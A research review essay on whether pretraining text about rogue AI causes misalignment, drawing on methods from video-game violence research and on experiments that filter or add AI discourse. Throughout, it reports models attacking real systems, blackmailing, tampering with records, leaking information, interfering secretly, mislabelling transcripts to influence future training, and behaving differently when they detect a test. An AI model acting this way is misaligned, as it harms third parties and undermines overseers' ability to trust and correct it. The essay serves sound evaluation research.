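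Reinforcement learning could teach misconduct directly by rewarding a model that cheats on its tasks, and the habit can then spread to other behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned on other tests around the time they began to hack rewards, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. If blackmail has this cause, its rate should climb during reinforcement learning and be low in copies of the model saved beforehand. If stories are the cause, the tendency should already be present by the end of pretraining. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* chose many bad actions before any post-training, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for those choices. However, they were picking one of two written options, which is very different from blackmailing someone by email.

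Stories and rewards could also work together. The *Shallow Beliefs* experiments included inoculation prompting, in which training prompts present the hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to hack. The harm therefore seems to depend on how training frames the hacking. A model that learns to hack may start to act like the kind of AI that cheats, and it would have learned what such an AI is like from pretraining.

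But another result from the same paper counts against a simple version of this idea. Training on synthetic documents made a model believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, and the model defended that belief in debate. According to the paper's full title, the documents still did not protect it against the wider misalignment. A model can evidently come to believe what documents say about AI without acting much differently.

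Anthropic looked for a cause in its training after it discovered that Claude models had attacked real computer systems in four security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model explained away evidence that stood in the way of its task. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples of this, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward biased reasoning. The company found no single root cause, and where the habit came from remains unknown.

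The four incidents also have little in common with the stories. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents. The models tried to finish their task and were careless about harming others. One would expect roughly this behavior from training that rewards finished tasks, and it might occur even if the corpus contained no science fiction.

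The remaining rival explanation is that the model suspects a test. If it believes that nobody in the scenario is real and so nobody can be hurt, it may do what the exercise seems to call for. This is easy to confuse with the plot version of the story account, since a contrived prompt can resemble both fiction and an exam. If suspicion were the cause, behaviour should improve as the scene becomes more convincing. Claude Opus 4 instead blackmailed more often in runs where it had judged the situation to be real. But the model's own judgement determined which runs fell into each group, so the groups may have differed in other respects.

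Anthropic used a better method on Claude Mythos 5, editing the evidence in the transcript and restarting the model from partway through. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains little of what it did. The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

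Editing and restarting would also suit the blackmail test. A researcher could take one transcript, remove the goal, the affair or the signs of a test one at a time, and rerun it from the same point to see what in the prompt triggers the blackmail. Finding out whether stories caused the tendency requires changing the training text, and psychologists have already learned how hard it is to change only one thing in a complicated piece of entertainment.

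### Games that differed in more than violence

In one experiment, participants played either *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game, or *Dance Dance Revolution*, in which players follow dance steps on a mat to pop songs. Those who had played *Mortal Kombat* reported more hostility, and the researcher attributed this to the violence. Elson (2014), in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Aggression Research*, uses the study to show how much besides violence can differ between two games. Shooting games tend to be fast, competitive and hard to control, while the puzzle games often used for comparison are slow and usually played alone. Each difference is a confound, something that varies with the suspected cause and could produce the effect by itself. Elson reviewed 145 studies with digital games from six journals and found that 29% had varied at least one factor by using entirely different commercial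 games.

Many researchers knew about the problem and tried to choose games that matched. They asked a few people to play and rate both games, and declared the games equivalent if the ratings of difficulty or excitement did not differ significantly. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017) explain in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* why this fails. A typical pilot test had about 20 participants, or 12 to 15 per game, so it could reliably detect only very large differences. The method also rewards careless testing, because a smaller pilot is less likely to find a significant difference between the games.

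In the worst case Hilgard and colleagues describe, 20 people compared a shooting game with a motocross game on 14 qualities. Their difficulty ratings differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap. The researchers had set a stricter threshold for significance because they were making 14 comparisons. The gap fell short of that threshold, so they concluded that the games were relatively well matched. When Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, they found them 3.6 times as probable if the games differed in difficulty as if they did not. Sceptics made the same mistake. One sceptical study used a soccer game and an early, peaceful part of a Western as non-violent controls, although the pilot data were strong evidence that these differed in difficulty and pace.

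Modifying a single game avoids most of this. For the experiment on 275 male students, Hilgard and colleagues made four versions of the 1994 shooting game *Doom II*. In the violent versions, players killed aliens that burst into gore. In the milder ones, the aliens were lost, silly-looking creatures, and players sent them home with a device like a remote control. Both the violent and the milder game had a hard version, where the aliens fought back, and an easy one, where they walked slowly towards the player and waited, so the researchers could estimate the effects of violence and difficulty separately.

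The researchers also checked that the changes had worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated the violent game 5.3 for violence and the milder one 2.2. Players did not find the violent game harder, or the hard game more violent.

After 15 minutes of play, each student read a partner's verdict on an essay he had written ("This is the stupidest thing I've ever read") and chose how long the partner would have to hold a fist in painfully cold water. Violence in the game lengthened the chosen time by 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to 0.35), and difficulty lengthened it by 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.34). The correlation of 0.21 in Anderson's meta-analysis corresponds to 0.43 standard deviations, which lies outside both intervals. The data favoured no effect over an effect of that size by about 14 to 1. They favoured no effect by only 2 to 1 over an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which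 defenders of the effect had estimated after correcting for publication bias.

The experiment has weaknesses of its own. Of the 446 students who took part, the researchers excluded 114 for guessing its purpose and others for technical errors. Of the rest, 29% chose the longest time available, which left them no room to show more aggression. The milder game still involved zapping aliens, so it may have had some of the same effect. An earlier modification, described by Elson, had the same problem because it replaced killing with freezing, which is also unpleasant for the target.

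Experiments with modified games also weaken the sceptical argument that difficulty explains the results of earlier experiments, which did not control for it. Difficulty had no detectable effect on aggression in Hilgard's experiment. In a smaller experiment with 90 participants, Elson and two co-authors replaced flamethrowers with a weapon that shoots rainbows and varied the difficulty separately, and neither change affected aggressive behaviour. Difficulty could have confounded the earlier results only if it affects aggression, and these experiments give little reason to think it does.

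### What counts as evil AI text

Even with a perfectly matched pair of games, researchers would still have to define "violent". Ferguson (2018), in *Violent Video Games, Sexist Video Games, and the Law*, objects that they usually count any game in which one character attacks another, which includes *Pac-Man*. He compares this to a category of violent literature that includes Shakespeare, Stephen King and the Bible. Ferguson has argued against the effects of violent games for years and co-supervised Elson's dissertation, but his objection does not depend on which side is right. If the category covers almost every game, researchers can infer little about any particular game from the category's average effect.

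"Evil AI text" has the same problem, because the category mixes fiction with other writing about AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed general discussion of AI as well as unflattering mentions of intelligent non-human beings, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The remaining data contained almost nothing about HAL, but also very little ordinary technology news. The documents that the researchers added to other models' training data mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. These choices suit a study of AI discourse as a whole, but they can't isolate the effect of fiction.

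The word "evil" is also a poor guide to which stories might teach a model to misbehave. If a robot in a story carries out a cruel owner's orders, the story shows an AI doing evil, but a model that imitated the robot would become more obedient and have no reason to blackmail its operators. In another story, a gentle AI deceives its brutal captors and escapes. Few readers would call that AI evil, but deception and escape are exactly what safety researchers worry about. A filter for villains would remove the first story and keep the second.

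Psychologists have begun to describe game violence by its components, such as how graphic, realistic or justified it is. Researchers could label texts about AI in a similar way. Useful labels would record whether the AI acts against its operators, whether it does so to preserve itself, whether the text presents the act as right, and how closely the AI resembles an assistant with an email account. Researchers could then vary one of these features at a time.

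### A matched set of training texts

The equivalent of the modified *Doom II* is a set of texts that share a setting and a sequence of events but differ in one respect. In one possible set, a harbour plans to replace the person or machine that directs its ships.

| Training text | What happens in it | What a comparison with the villainous AI story isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Villainous AI, fiction | The harbour's AI learns that a new system will replace it, and falsifies the new system's trial results | – |
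| Human villain, fiction | A human controller learns of the same plan and falsifies the same results | Whether the wrongdoer has to be an AI |
| Well-behaved AI, fiction | The AI has the same chance to falsify the results, leaves them alone and hands over its work | Whether the AI's conduct matters, with the plot held constant |
| AI risk, non-fiction | An article explains why an AI facing replacement might falsify trial results | Whether a story adds anything to the bare idea |
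| Neutral AI | The AI directs ships on an ordinary day, and nobody plans to replace it | What the whole villain plot adds to the mere presence of an AI |

The plot deliberately leaves out blackmail, which is the behaviour the test measures. If the stories included it, a higher rate might mean only that the model had learned that specific behaviour from them. A rise in blackmail after stories about falsified results would show that the stories had a more general effect. A real experiment would need thousands of such sets, with hospitals, farms and banks as well as harbours, so that the result did not depend on one plot.

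Suppose, for illustration, that models trained on the neutral text blackmail in 20% of runs, and those trained on the text about a villainous AI do so in 32%. If the rate for the text about a human villain is 30%, training on wrongdoing accounts for 10 of the 12 points of increase, and making the wrongdoer an AI adds only 2. If that rate is 21%, making the wrongdoer an AI adds 11 points, as the story account predicts.

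The neutral text also makes it possible to separate the effect of the bad AI from that of the good one. Suppose the misbehaviour rate is 20% with neutral text, 32% with the bad AI and 8% with the good AI. Without the neutral result, someone might attribute the whole 24-point gap to the bad AI, when half of it came from the good one. This is a real risk, since the good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* moved the scores much further than the bad ones did. Many of those good documents also describe an AI that considers the harmful option before rejecting it, so a story about a well-behaved AI can still teach a model what misbehaviour looks like.

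A sixth text, with a human controller who behaves well, would complete the design. The story with the human villain has no AI, so if it affects models differently, the cause could be the absence of a bad AI or the absence of any AI. With good and bad versions of both characters, researchers can compare the effect of an AI's bad conduct with the effect of a person's.

The non-fiction article is the hardest to match because it has no dialogue or suspense and describes what an AI might do, while the story describes what one did. Adding a news report of the harbour incident, presented as fact, would help because it keeps the events and changes the form. If the story and the report have the same effect but the article has less, the effect depends on concrete events rather than on fiction as such.

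Every version should also have the same number of tokens, which is easy to get wrong. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a small model compassion for animals through either documents or questions and answers. The model trained on documents scored 77% on their test, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the second model's roughly 0.19 million, because models in chat training normally learn only from the assistant's replies. The result therefore cannot show that documents are the better format, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that it compares whole training methods.

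Writing a villain's story and then deleting the villainy may not produce a good matched pair, because what remains can still affect the model. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on machine-written logs of an AI agent at work. In some logs the agent did harm, for instance by shutting down another agent's process. Training on these raised the rate at which the model leaked confidential information from 4.6% to 24.9%. Dixit then had a model remove every harmful step and trained on what remained, and the rate was 24.6%. Logs written to be harmless from the start produced a rate of 15.5%. The experiment does not identify what in the edited logs still carried the effect, but it may have been the choice of tools or the order of the steps.

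These are logs, not stories, and each rate comes from one model and one test prompt. Still, it is safer to write every version afresh from a shared outline. The harmless logs also more than tripled the leaking, which is another reason to compare a model trained on the villain's story with one trained on neutral text, rather than with one that had no extra training. Harmless logs written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led to 15.5% leaking and those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 11.0%, so one model should write all the versions, and a second model should then write the whole set again.

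Researchers should also match the texts on how predictable they are to the model. A model generally learns more from text it predicts poorly, so a story about an honest computer might have a large effect simply because such stories are rare. Researchers can measure this by checking how well the model predicts each version before training. They can do so for thousands of texts with little computation, which makes it a far better check than having 20 students rate two games. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate, and not treat a non-significant difference as proof of a match.

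If every model then gets the same post-training and test prompts, neither the goal in the prompt nor the rewards in reinforcement learning can create a systematic difference between the groups. Post-training could still erase an existing difference. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage of the documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Researchers would therefore have to test each model both before and after post-training.

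## Measuring misbehaviour

Even if the training texts are well matched, the experiment still needs a test that measures misbehaviour. Psychologists studying aggression had the same problem. They could not let participants seriously hurt one another, so they used a milder act to stand in for real violence, most often a blast of noise.

### The noise-blast task

In the competitive reaction time task, a participant plays a reaction game, often over 25 rounds, against a supposed stranger who is really a computer program. Before each round, the participant chooses how loud a noise the stranger will hear after losing, and usually how long it will last. When the participant loses, they hear a noise through headphones that the stranger has supposedly chosen. The program decides who wins and how loud that noise is. Researchers count it as more aggressive when participants choose louder and longer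 blasts. The original version, from 1967, used electric shocks.

A loud blast counts as aggression only if the participant means to do harm. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, accept that an unpleasant noise can count as mild harm, but they doubt that researchers can tell why a participant chose it. A participant may intend a single very loud blast as a deterrent. Some participants guess that the study is about aggression and do what they think the researchers want. Outside the laboratory, someone who felt insulted could complain or ask for an apology, but participants can respond only with noise, so researchers can't distinguish a protest from an attack in the data.

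Participants also copy their opponent. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed three experiments that had used the task. In two of them, the noise a participant had just received explained roughly a third or more of the variation in the noise they chose next, and in the third, about 15%.

### How the choice of score changes the result

After 25 rounds, a researcher has to turn up to 50 numbers per participant into a score. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, report 157 scoring methods in 130 publications that used the task. Most methods appear only once, and researchers rarely explain their choice. Some methods average the volume, some multiply it by the duration or the square root of the duration, and others use only the first round.

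Suppose the players in an experiment choose a volume from 1 to 10 in each of eight rounds. Everyone who has played a violent game chooses 3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 9, 3 and 4, and everyone who has played a non-violent game chooses 6, 5, 4, 5, 5, 6, 4 and 5.

| Score | Violent game | Non-violent game | Apparent effect of the violent game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume | 5 | 5 | None |
| Number of loud blasts (8 to 10) | 3 | 0 | More aggression |
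| Volume in the first round | 3 | 6 | Less aggression |

Researchers have published results with all three scores, and each has an advantage. The average uses all the data, loud blasts are the most clearly aggressive, and the first round comes before the opponent has provoked the participant.

Something similar happened with real data from one of the three experiments, in which 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher or a gun that fired tennis balls. Those with the grenade launcher chose both very loud and very quiet blasts more often. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in average volume was not. As Elson and colleagues point out, the same experiment could therefore show that violent games raise aggression, lower it or have no effect.

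The researchers compared 13 published scores. If the scores were independent and the game had no effect, there would be a 49% chance of at least one significant result. The scores overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above the 5% that readers expect.

The problem persists in recent work. Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, checked whether 53 participants sent longer or louder noise when the opponent provoked them more. The result was significant for duration (p = 0.028) but not for volume (p = 0.058). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Neither result would have been significant with the more common two-sided test.

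### The case for the task

Defenders of the task have considerable evidence. In studies summarised by Lobbestael and colleagues, participants behave consistently across rounds and choose more noise after provocation or alcohol, and people who describe themselves as aggressive also choose more. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* reports two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 people, that used one fixed version of the task. The scores agreed with other laboratory measures of aggression and rose after provocation. The evidence was mixed on whether the scores relate to behaviour outside the laboratory and whether they measure aggression rather than something else.

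*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that flexibility is also useful, because different questions call for different versions of the task. It adds that there is little evidence of misuse and that preregistration can increase confidence in the findings. Even without misuse, though, a researcher who looks at several reasonable scores and honestly believes that the significant one is the most sensitive will publish too many false positives.

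Laboratory results may also fail to match what happens elsewhere. Anderson and Bushman (1997) examined this problem in aggression research in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, and a follow-up across 38 topics in psychology concluded that laboratory findings do carry over. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons between laboratory and field. Agreement varied widely between areas of psychology, and effects from social psychology, which produced much of the work on violent games, changed direction between laboratory and field most often.

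Other researchers designed a better task, the Tangram Help/Hurt Task, in which a participant picks 11 puzzles for a stranger, who wins a prize by solving 10 of them in time. Easy puzzles help, hard ones hurt, and medium ones do neither, so nobody has to choose between degrees of harm. Kjaervik et al. (2024), a team that includes both Anderson and Bushman, reviewed 52 studies of the task with 11,060 participants and found that the scores mostly followed the expected patterns. Motives are still hard to judge, since someone may assign hard puzzles because they think a prize should be earned, but researchers can at least ask participants afterwards to explain their choices.

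The noise-blast task probably measures something related to aggression, but a particular result is still hard to judge if the researchers could have chosen how to score the task after seeing the data.

### Questions, simulations and incidents

Researchers who study models can choose between three kinds of outcome: forced-choice questions, simulated agent scenarios and incidents in real use.

A forced-choice question describes a situation and asks which of two actions an AI would take. Each question takes little compute, so researchers can ask thousands, and scoring the answers needs no judgement. Even a small pretrained model that cannot use tools can answer them, so they are practical for retraining experiments.

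The answers show how a model predicts an AI will behave, or how it describes itself. If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, these predictions are a step towards misbehaviour, so they are worth measuring. But a model that picks "option B: copy yourself to another server" may only have learned how AI systems behave in stories, and a person who had read the same novels might give the same answer.

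Forced-choice questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because picking a harmful option from a list is much easier than doing harm with tools. With tools, the model has to notice an opportunity and think of the harmful act itself, then carry it out over several steps, any of which might go wrong or prompt it to stop.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up its files, which include the record of a suspicious payment to the founder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. When models helped with harmful requests like this one, it was generally because they had not recognised the harm. A multiple-choice question that listed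 "help the founder hide the payment" as an option would have pointed out the harm to them.

Agent scenarios come closer to the behaviour that people worry about, since the model has to act. They can show that a model will engage in a certain kind of misconduct under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. The scene may also be as artificial as a game of noise blasts. The blackmail test shares a weakness with that game, because its designers had removed the milder options that the model preferred.

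Incidents in real use avoid the artificiality of laboratory tests. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which a volunteer-run software project turned down code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer who had rejected it. This shows that an agent can do this outside a laboratory, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agents have had their code rejected and behaved well. Incidents also reach the public only if someone notices them. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of stories, because there is no matching agent, trained without the stories, that received the same rejection.

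For a causal test, behaviour in agent scenarios is the best main outcome if the models are capable enough to act in them. Forced-choice questions can then show whether the stories also changed the models' expectations, and incidents can help researchers choose which scenarios to build.

### What twenty runs can show

The 2026 case studies are a useful example of how to report agent scenarios. In each run, an AI auditing agent played the people involved while the model under test did its work. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. GPT-5.5 then read every transcript and categorised it by what the model had done, such as tampering with records. The researchers reported each rate with a 95% confidence interval, using the Wilson method, which works well for small samples and for rates near zero.

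With 20 runs, these intervals are wide. One scenario tests whether an agent that comes to believe its company is misreporting a safety result will send confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, the highest rate of the 13 models tested, while six models never did. A result of 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 36%, and a result of 0 in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are too few to rank models.

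Some differences between models are too large to be chance. DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered them in none. Lynch and colleagues advise caution even about differences this large, because they searched for scenarios in which models failed. They wrote situations, tried them on a few models and revised them until something interesting happened.

Choosing a scenario because one model misbehaves in it can bias a comparison with another model. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of runs on average across 50 scenarios, but not in the same scenarios. A researcher tries all 50 on the first model and keeps the one with the highest rate, which might be 60%. The second model will probably misbehave in about 10% of runs on that scenario, so it will look far safer although the two are equally bad overall. The confidence intervals don't reveal this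 bias, because they only reflect variation between runs of the same scenario.

The same problem could arise in an experiment on stories. If researchers refined their scenarios on the model trained with rogue-AI stories, that model would appear to misbehave more even if the stories had no effect. They should develop the scenarios on other models and keep the scenarios unchanged after that.

Agent scenarios also have a scoring problem much like that of the noise blasts. In another scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. The judge recorded whether the agent interfered secretly, openly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3 never interfered secretly, so they score the same if only secret interference counts. But Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 3 of 20, so their scores differ if open interference counts too. Either score is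 reasonable, depending on whether the test is meant to measure secret interference or any interference.

Sometimes the behaviour of interest is too hard to score. The scenario about the safety result drew attention because Claude Opus 4.5 had encouraged an employee to disclose information. It did so over many messages, most of them reasonable on their own, and Lynch and colleagues had no automated judge that could reliably identify the pattern. They counted only disclosures the model made itself, and Opus 4.5 scored zero by that measure.

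### Tests that models recognise or remember

People who guess what a study is about may change their behaviour, and so may models. In the scenario about the disputed experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, this difference gives little reason to think that recognising a possible test caused the interference. But the model that most often mentioned a possible test also interfered secretly most often, and Lynch and colleagues could not rule out a connection. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

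A stronger method is to alter the model's internal activity. Lynch and colleagues cite work in which researchers suppressed the signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent being tested, and its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that the 0% rate depended partly on the model detecting the test, although suppressing the signals may have had other effects too.

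Models' ability to detect tests is a particular problem for experiments that remove text about AI. Such text includes descriptions of how researchers test AI systems, so a model trained without it may be worse at detecting a test. If models behave better when they detect a test, the filtered model would lose that advantage, and its score might stay the same or get worse even if filtering had improved its behaviour in ordinary use.

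A model may also have read about the specific test. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic has said that its later models may have seen descriptions of the blackmail scenario during pretraining. A low blackmail rate could then mean that the model has learned the right response to this one test. Contamination could also raise the rate, because a news story about Claude blackmailing an executive is also a text about a misbehaving AI. Filtering out AI discourse removes these stories along with the science fiction, so a change in the blackmail rate could come from removing either.

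Researchers can avoid most of this by writing new scenarios after collecting the training data and keeping the scenarios private until the experiment is over. Lynch and colleagues put 760 transcripts online for the three scenarios described here. These let others check the results, but future models may well train on them.

### Models as graders

Reading thousands of long transcripts is tedious, so researchers usually have another model grade them. Lynch and colleagues tested how far such graders can be trusted. They showed various models 18 transcripts and asked whether the AI in each had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds every time.

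In one version, Claude Mythos Preview was told that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models out of such behaviour, and it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The error rate was 16.7% when it was told that developers would use the "yes" transcripts instead, and 27.8% when the prompt included no consequence. The transcripts were the same each time, so the difference came from what the grader was told about how its labels would be used.

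Models from other developers had far lower error rates in the first version, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that they are better graders in general, because the transcripts involved causes that Claude models are especially inclined to defend. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to choose.

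Even a technical setting can change a measured error rate. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 50.0% to 74.4% when the researchers allowed longer answers, because the old limit had cut off some responses before the model gave its label.

In an experiment on stories, a grader's errors matter most when they differ between the two groups. Suppose models trained with and without the stories both misbehave in 20% of runs. If the grader misses half the cases in both groups, the measured rate will be 10% for each, which is too low but creates no false difference. If it misses half the cases only among the models trained without the stories, perhaps because those models describe their actions more politely, the measured rates will be 20% with the stories and 10% without, and the stories will seem to have doubled the rate. Researchers should therefore hide from the grader which group a transcript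 comes from and what the labels are for, and check a random sample from each group by hand.

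## Experiments that add or remove the material

Once researchers can measure misbehaviour, they can change a model's training data and test whether its misbehaviour changes. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the first controlled experiments of this kind. The researchers removed text about AI from one model's training data and added more of it to others', and the models' answers changed a great deal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported adding the same documents to the training data of a far more capable model. The documents again affected its answers to the original questions but made no consistent difference in more realistic tests.

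### The models and the questions

For *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The main comparison has four models:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- The filtered model learned from the same text without the 9.3% of pretraining data that a blocklist had flagged.
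- A third model learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves.
- A fourth learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the third and fourth models' training data.

Each model answered 4,174 questions that offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI risk, and the other 1,503 based on a textbook.

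The researchers generated the synthetic documents from the article questions, about 2,800 bad ones and as many good ones for each question. A model trained on these documents was therefore trained on many descriptions of an AI in almost exactly the situation it was asked about. The researchers made no documents from the textbook questions, which test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

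The researchers also trained some models on the documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens added after midtraining. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for most of these models. The figures after post-training come from tests with no system prompt, the standing instruction that normally precedes a conversation.

| Training text | Before post-training: articles | Before: textbook | After post-training: articles | After: textbook |
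|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad documents at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Good documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good documents at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

### Taking the text out

Filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. This comparison is the most relevant to the debate about rogue-AI stories because it is the only one that tests the effect of text already on the web.

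But the filter removed nearly all AI discourse, not only stories. It excluded any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or transformers even once, and any that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous", wherever they appeared. It removed a report on a public meeting about military AI ethics and a podcast transcript that contained one remark about humans fighting another intelligent species. The researchers accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 14-point drop came from removing fiction.

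The two models also differed in other ways. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of documents that had passed the filter, so the filtered model trained on less varied text. The unfiltered model was built on a checkpoint, or saved copy, from an earlier project. Each condition also had only one training run. The published error bars, of one or two percentage points, come from asking every question in eight ways, with four wordings and both orders of the options, so they measure how much the answers vary with the prompt but not with the training seed. The researchers lacked the resources for repeated runs, and cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds. That evidence makes it less likely that a 14-point gap is due to chance, but these data cannot rule it out.

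Guessing is another problem. A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and the unfiltered model's 45% is close to that. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. If a model picks the first option regardless of content in a fifth of the questions, and chooses the misaligned action in 31% of the rest, it will score 35%. A position bias of that size, which is at the upper end of what most prompts produced, would explain about 4 of the 14 points.

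Guessing would have pushed the filtered model's score up towards 50%, so it cannot explain the result. The researchers suspect that this model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, since its scores on a personality test were close to chance. On the misalignment questions, it still chose the aligned action more often than not. Perhaps its answers reflected training text about people, who are usually expected to be honest and follow the rules at work.

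After post-training, the gap between the two models was only 4 points on each set of questions. When the system prompt said "You are an AI assistant", the gap on the article questions widened to 10 points, because the unfiltered model's rate rose from 35% to 41% while the filtered model's stayed at 31%. One would expect this if models apply what they have read about AI systems to themselves. But the same sentence lowered the rates of two published models of similar size that had not gone through this filter, Llama 2 (from 44% to 30%) and OLMo 2 (from 17% to 13%). The rise may therefore be peculiar to one unfiltered model.

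### Putting text in

Adding bad documents throughout training had a surprisingly small effect on models tested before post-training. The rate rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions, about what guessing would produce, and stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. Adding good documents lowered the rates to 9% and 6%, respectively.

The bad documents had a much larger effect when they came late in training. The models trained on them only in midtraining or at the very end received about 500 million tokens of them, a tenth or less of what the other model received, yet made the misaligned choice in 67% and 74% of article questions. Their rates on the textbook questions were nearly as high.

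These late additions are the best evidence in the study that text about misbehaving AI can make a model choose misbehaviour. Guessing cannot explain rates this far above 50%. Differences between pretraining runs cannot explain them either, because the models started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model. Documents showing an AI behaving well in the same situations, added at the same point, brought the rate down to 1%. The two sets of documents differ mainly in what the AI does and why, so the 73-point gap must come largely from that difference.

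The implications for novels and films are less clear. Ordinary stories about rogue AI are scattered through pretraining, so they are timed more like the documents that had the weaker effect. The synthetic documents are also much more direct than most fiction. They average roughly 740 tokens and were meant to explain what the AI did, why its preferences led to that choice, and why it rejected the alternative. Novelists usually leave much of this for the reader to infer.

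The wording of the questions may also have exaggerated the documents' effect. In many of the published examples, the aligned option includes a drawback ("even though this might...") and the misaligned option includes an excuse ("since..."). A model trained on thousands of accounts of an AI accepting drawbacks might choose the first kind of sentence without having learned much about how to behave. Both question sets share this style, so good results on the textbook questions do not rule out this explanation.

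### What survived later training

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training. They first trained each model to imitate about two million example conversations, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers to make a model favour the better kind. The model trained on good documents throughout remained the best of the main four, at 13% on the article questions.

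The model trained on bad documents throughout now did better than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. The difference on the textbook questions was 10 points. If training on documents about misbehaving AI simply made a model misbehave, this model should have done worse. But the models trained on the bad documents late still did worse than the unfiltered model, at 45% and 46%. The same kind of document therefore helped or harmed the finished model depending on when it appeared in training. With one run of each, the improvement may also have been a fluke.

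In the model trained on bad documents throughout, the misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The researchers could not explain the drop and found no obvious mistake in the set-up. Whatever made this model improve may have started before post-training.

Filtering out bad text added little once a model had good documents. After post-training, a model with both scored 16% (lower is better), compared with 13% for good documents and unfiltered text. Before post-training, the combination was slightly better, at 4% against 9%. For a developer who wants better answers on this test, adding good text is more useful than removing bad text. We can't conclude from this whether the bad text caused the bad answers, because good text can offset many different causes.

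The researchers also trained the models further on more than 700 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates barely changed. But the good documents did not protect the models against harmful training. All four main models became broadly misaligned after a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

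In the experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, later training soon erased the advantage gained from documents about compassion for animals. But their model was trained on only about a thousandth as much such text as the models that were given documents throughout training. They also used a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Either difference could explain why the effect faded so quickly.

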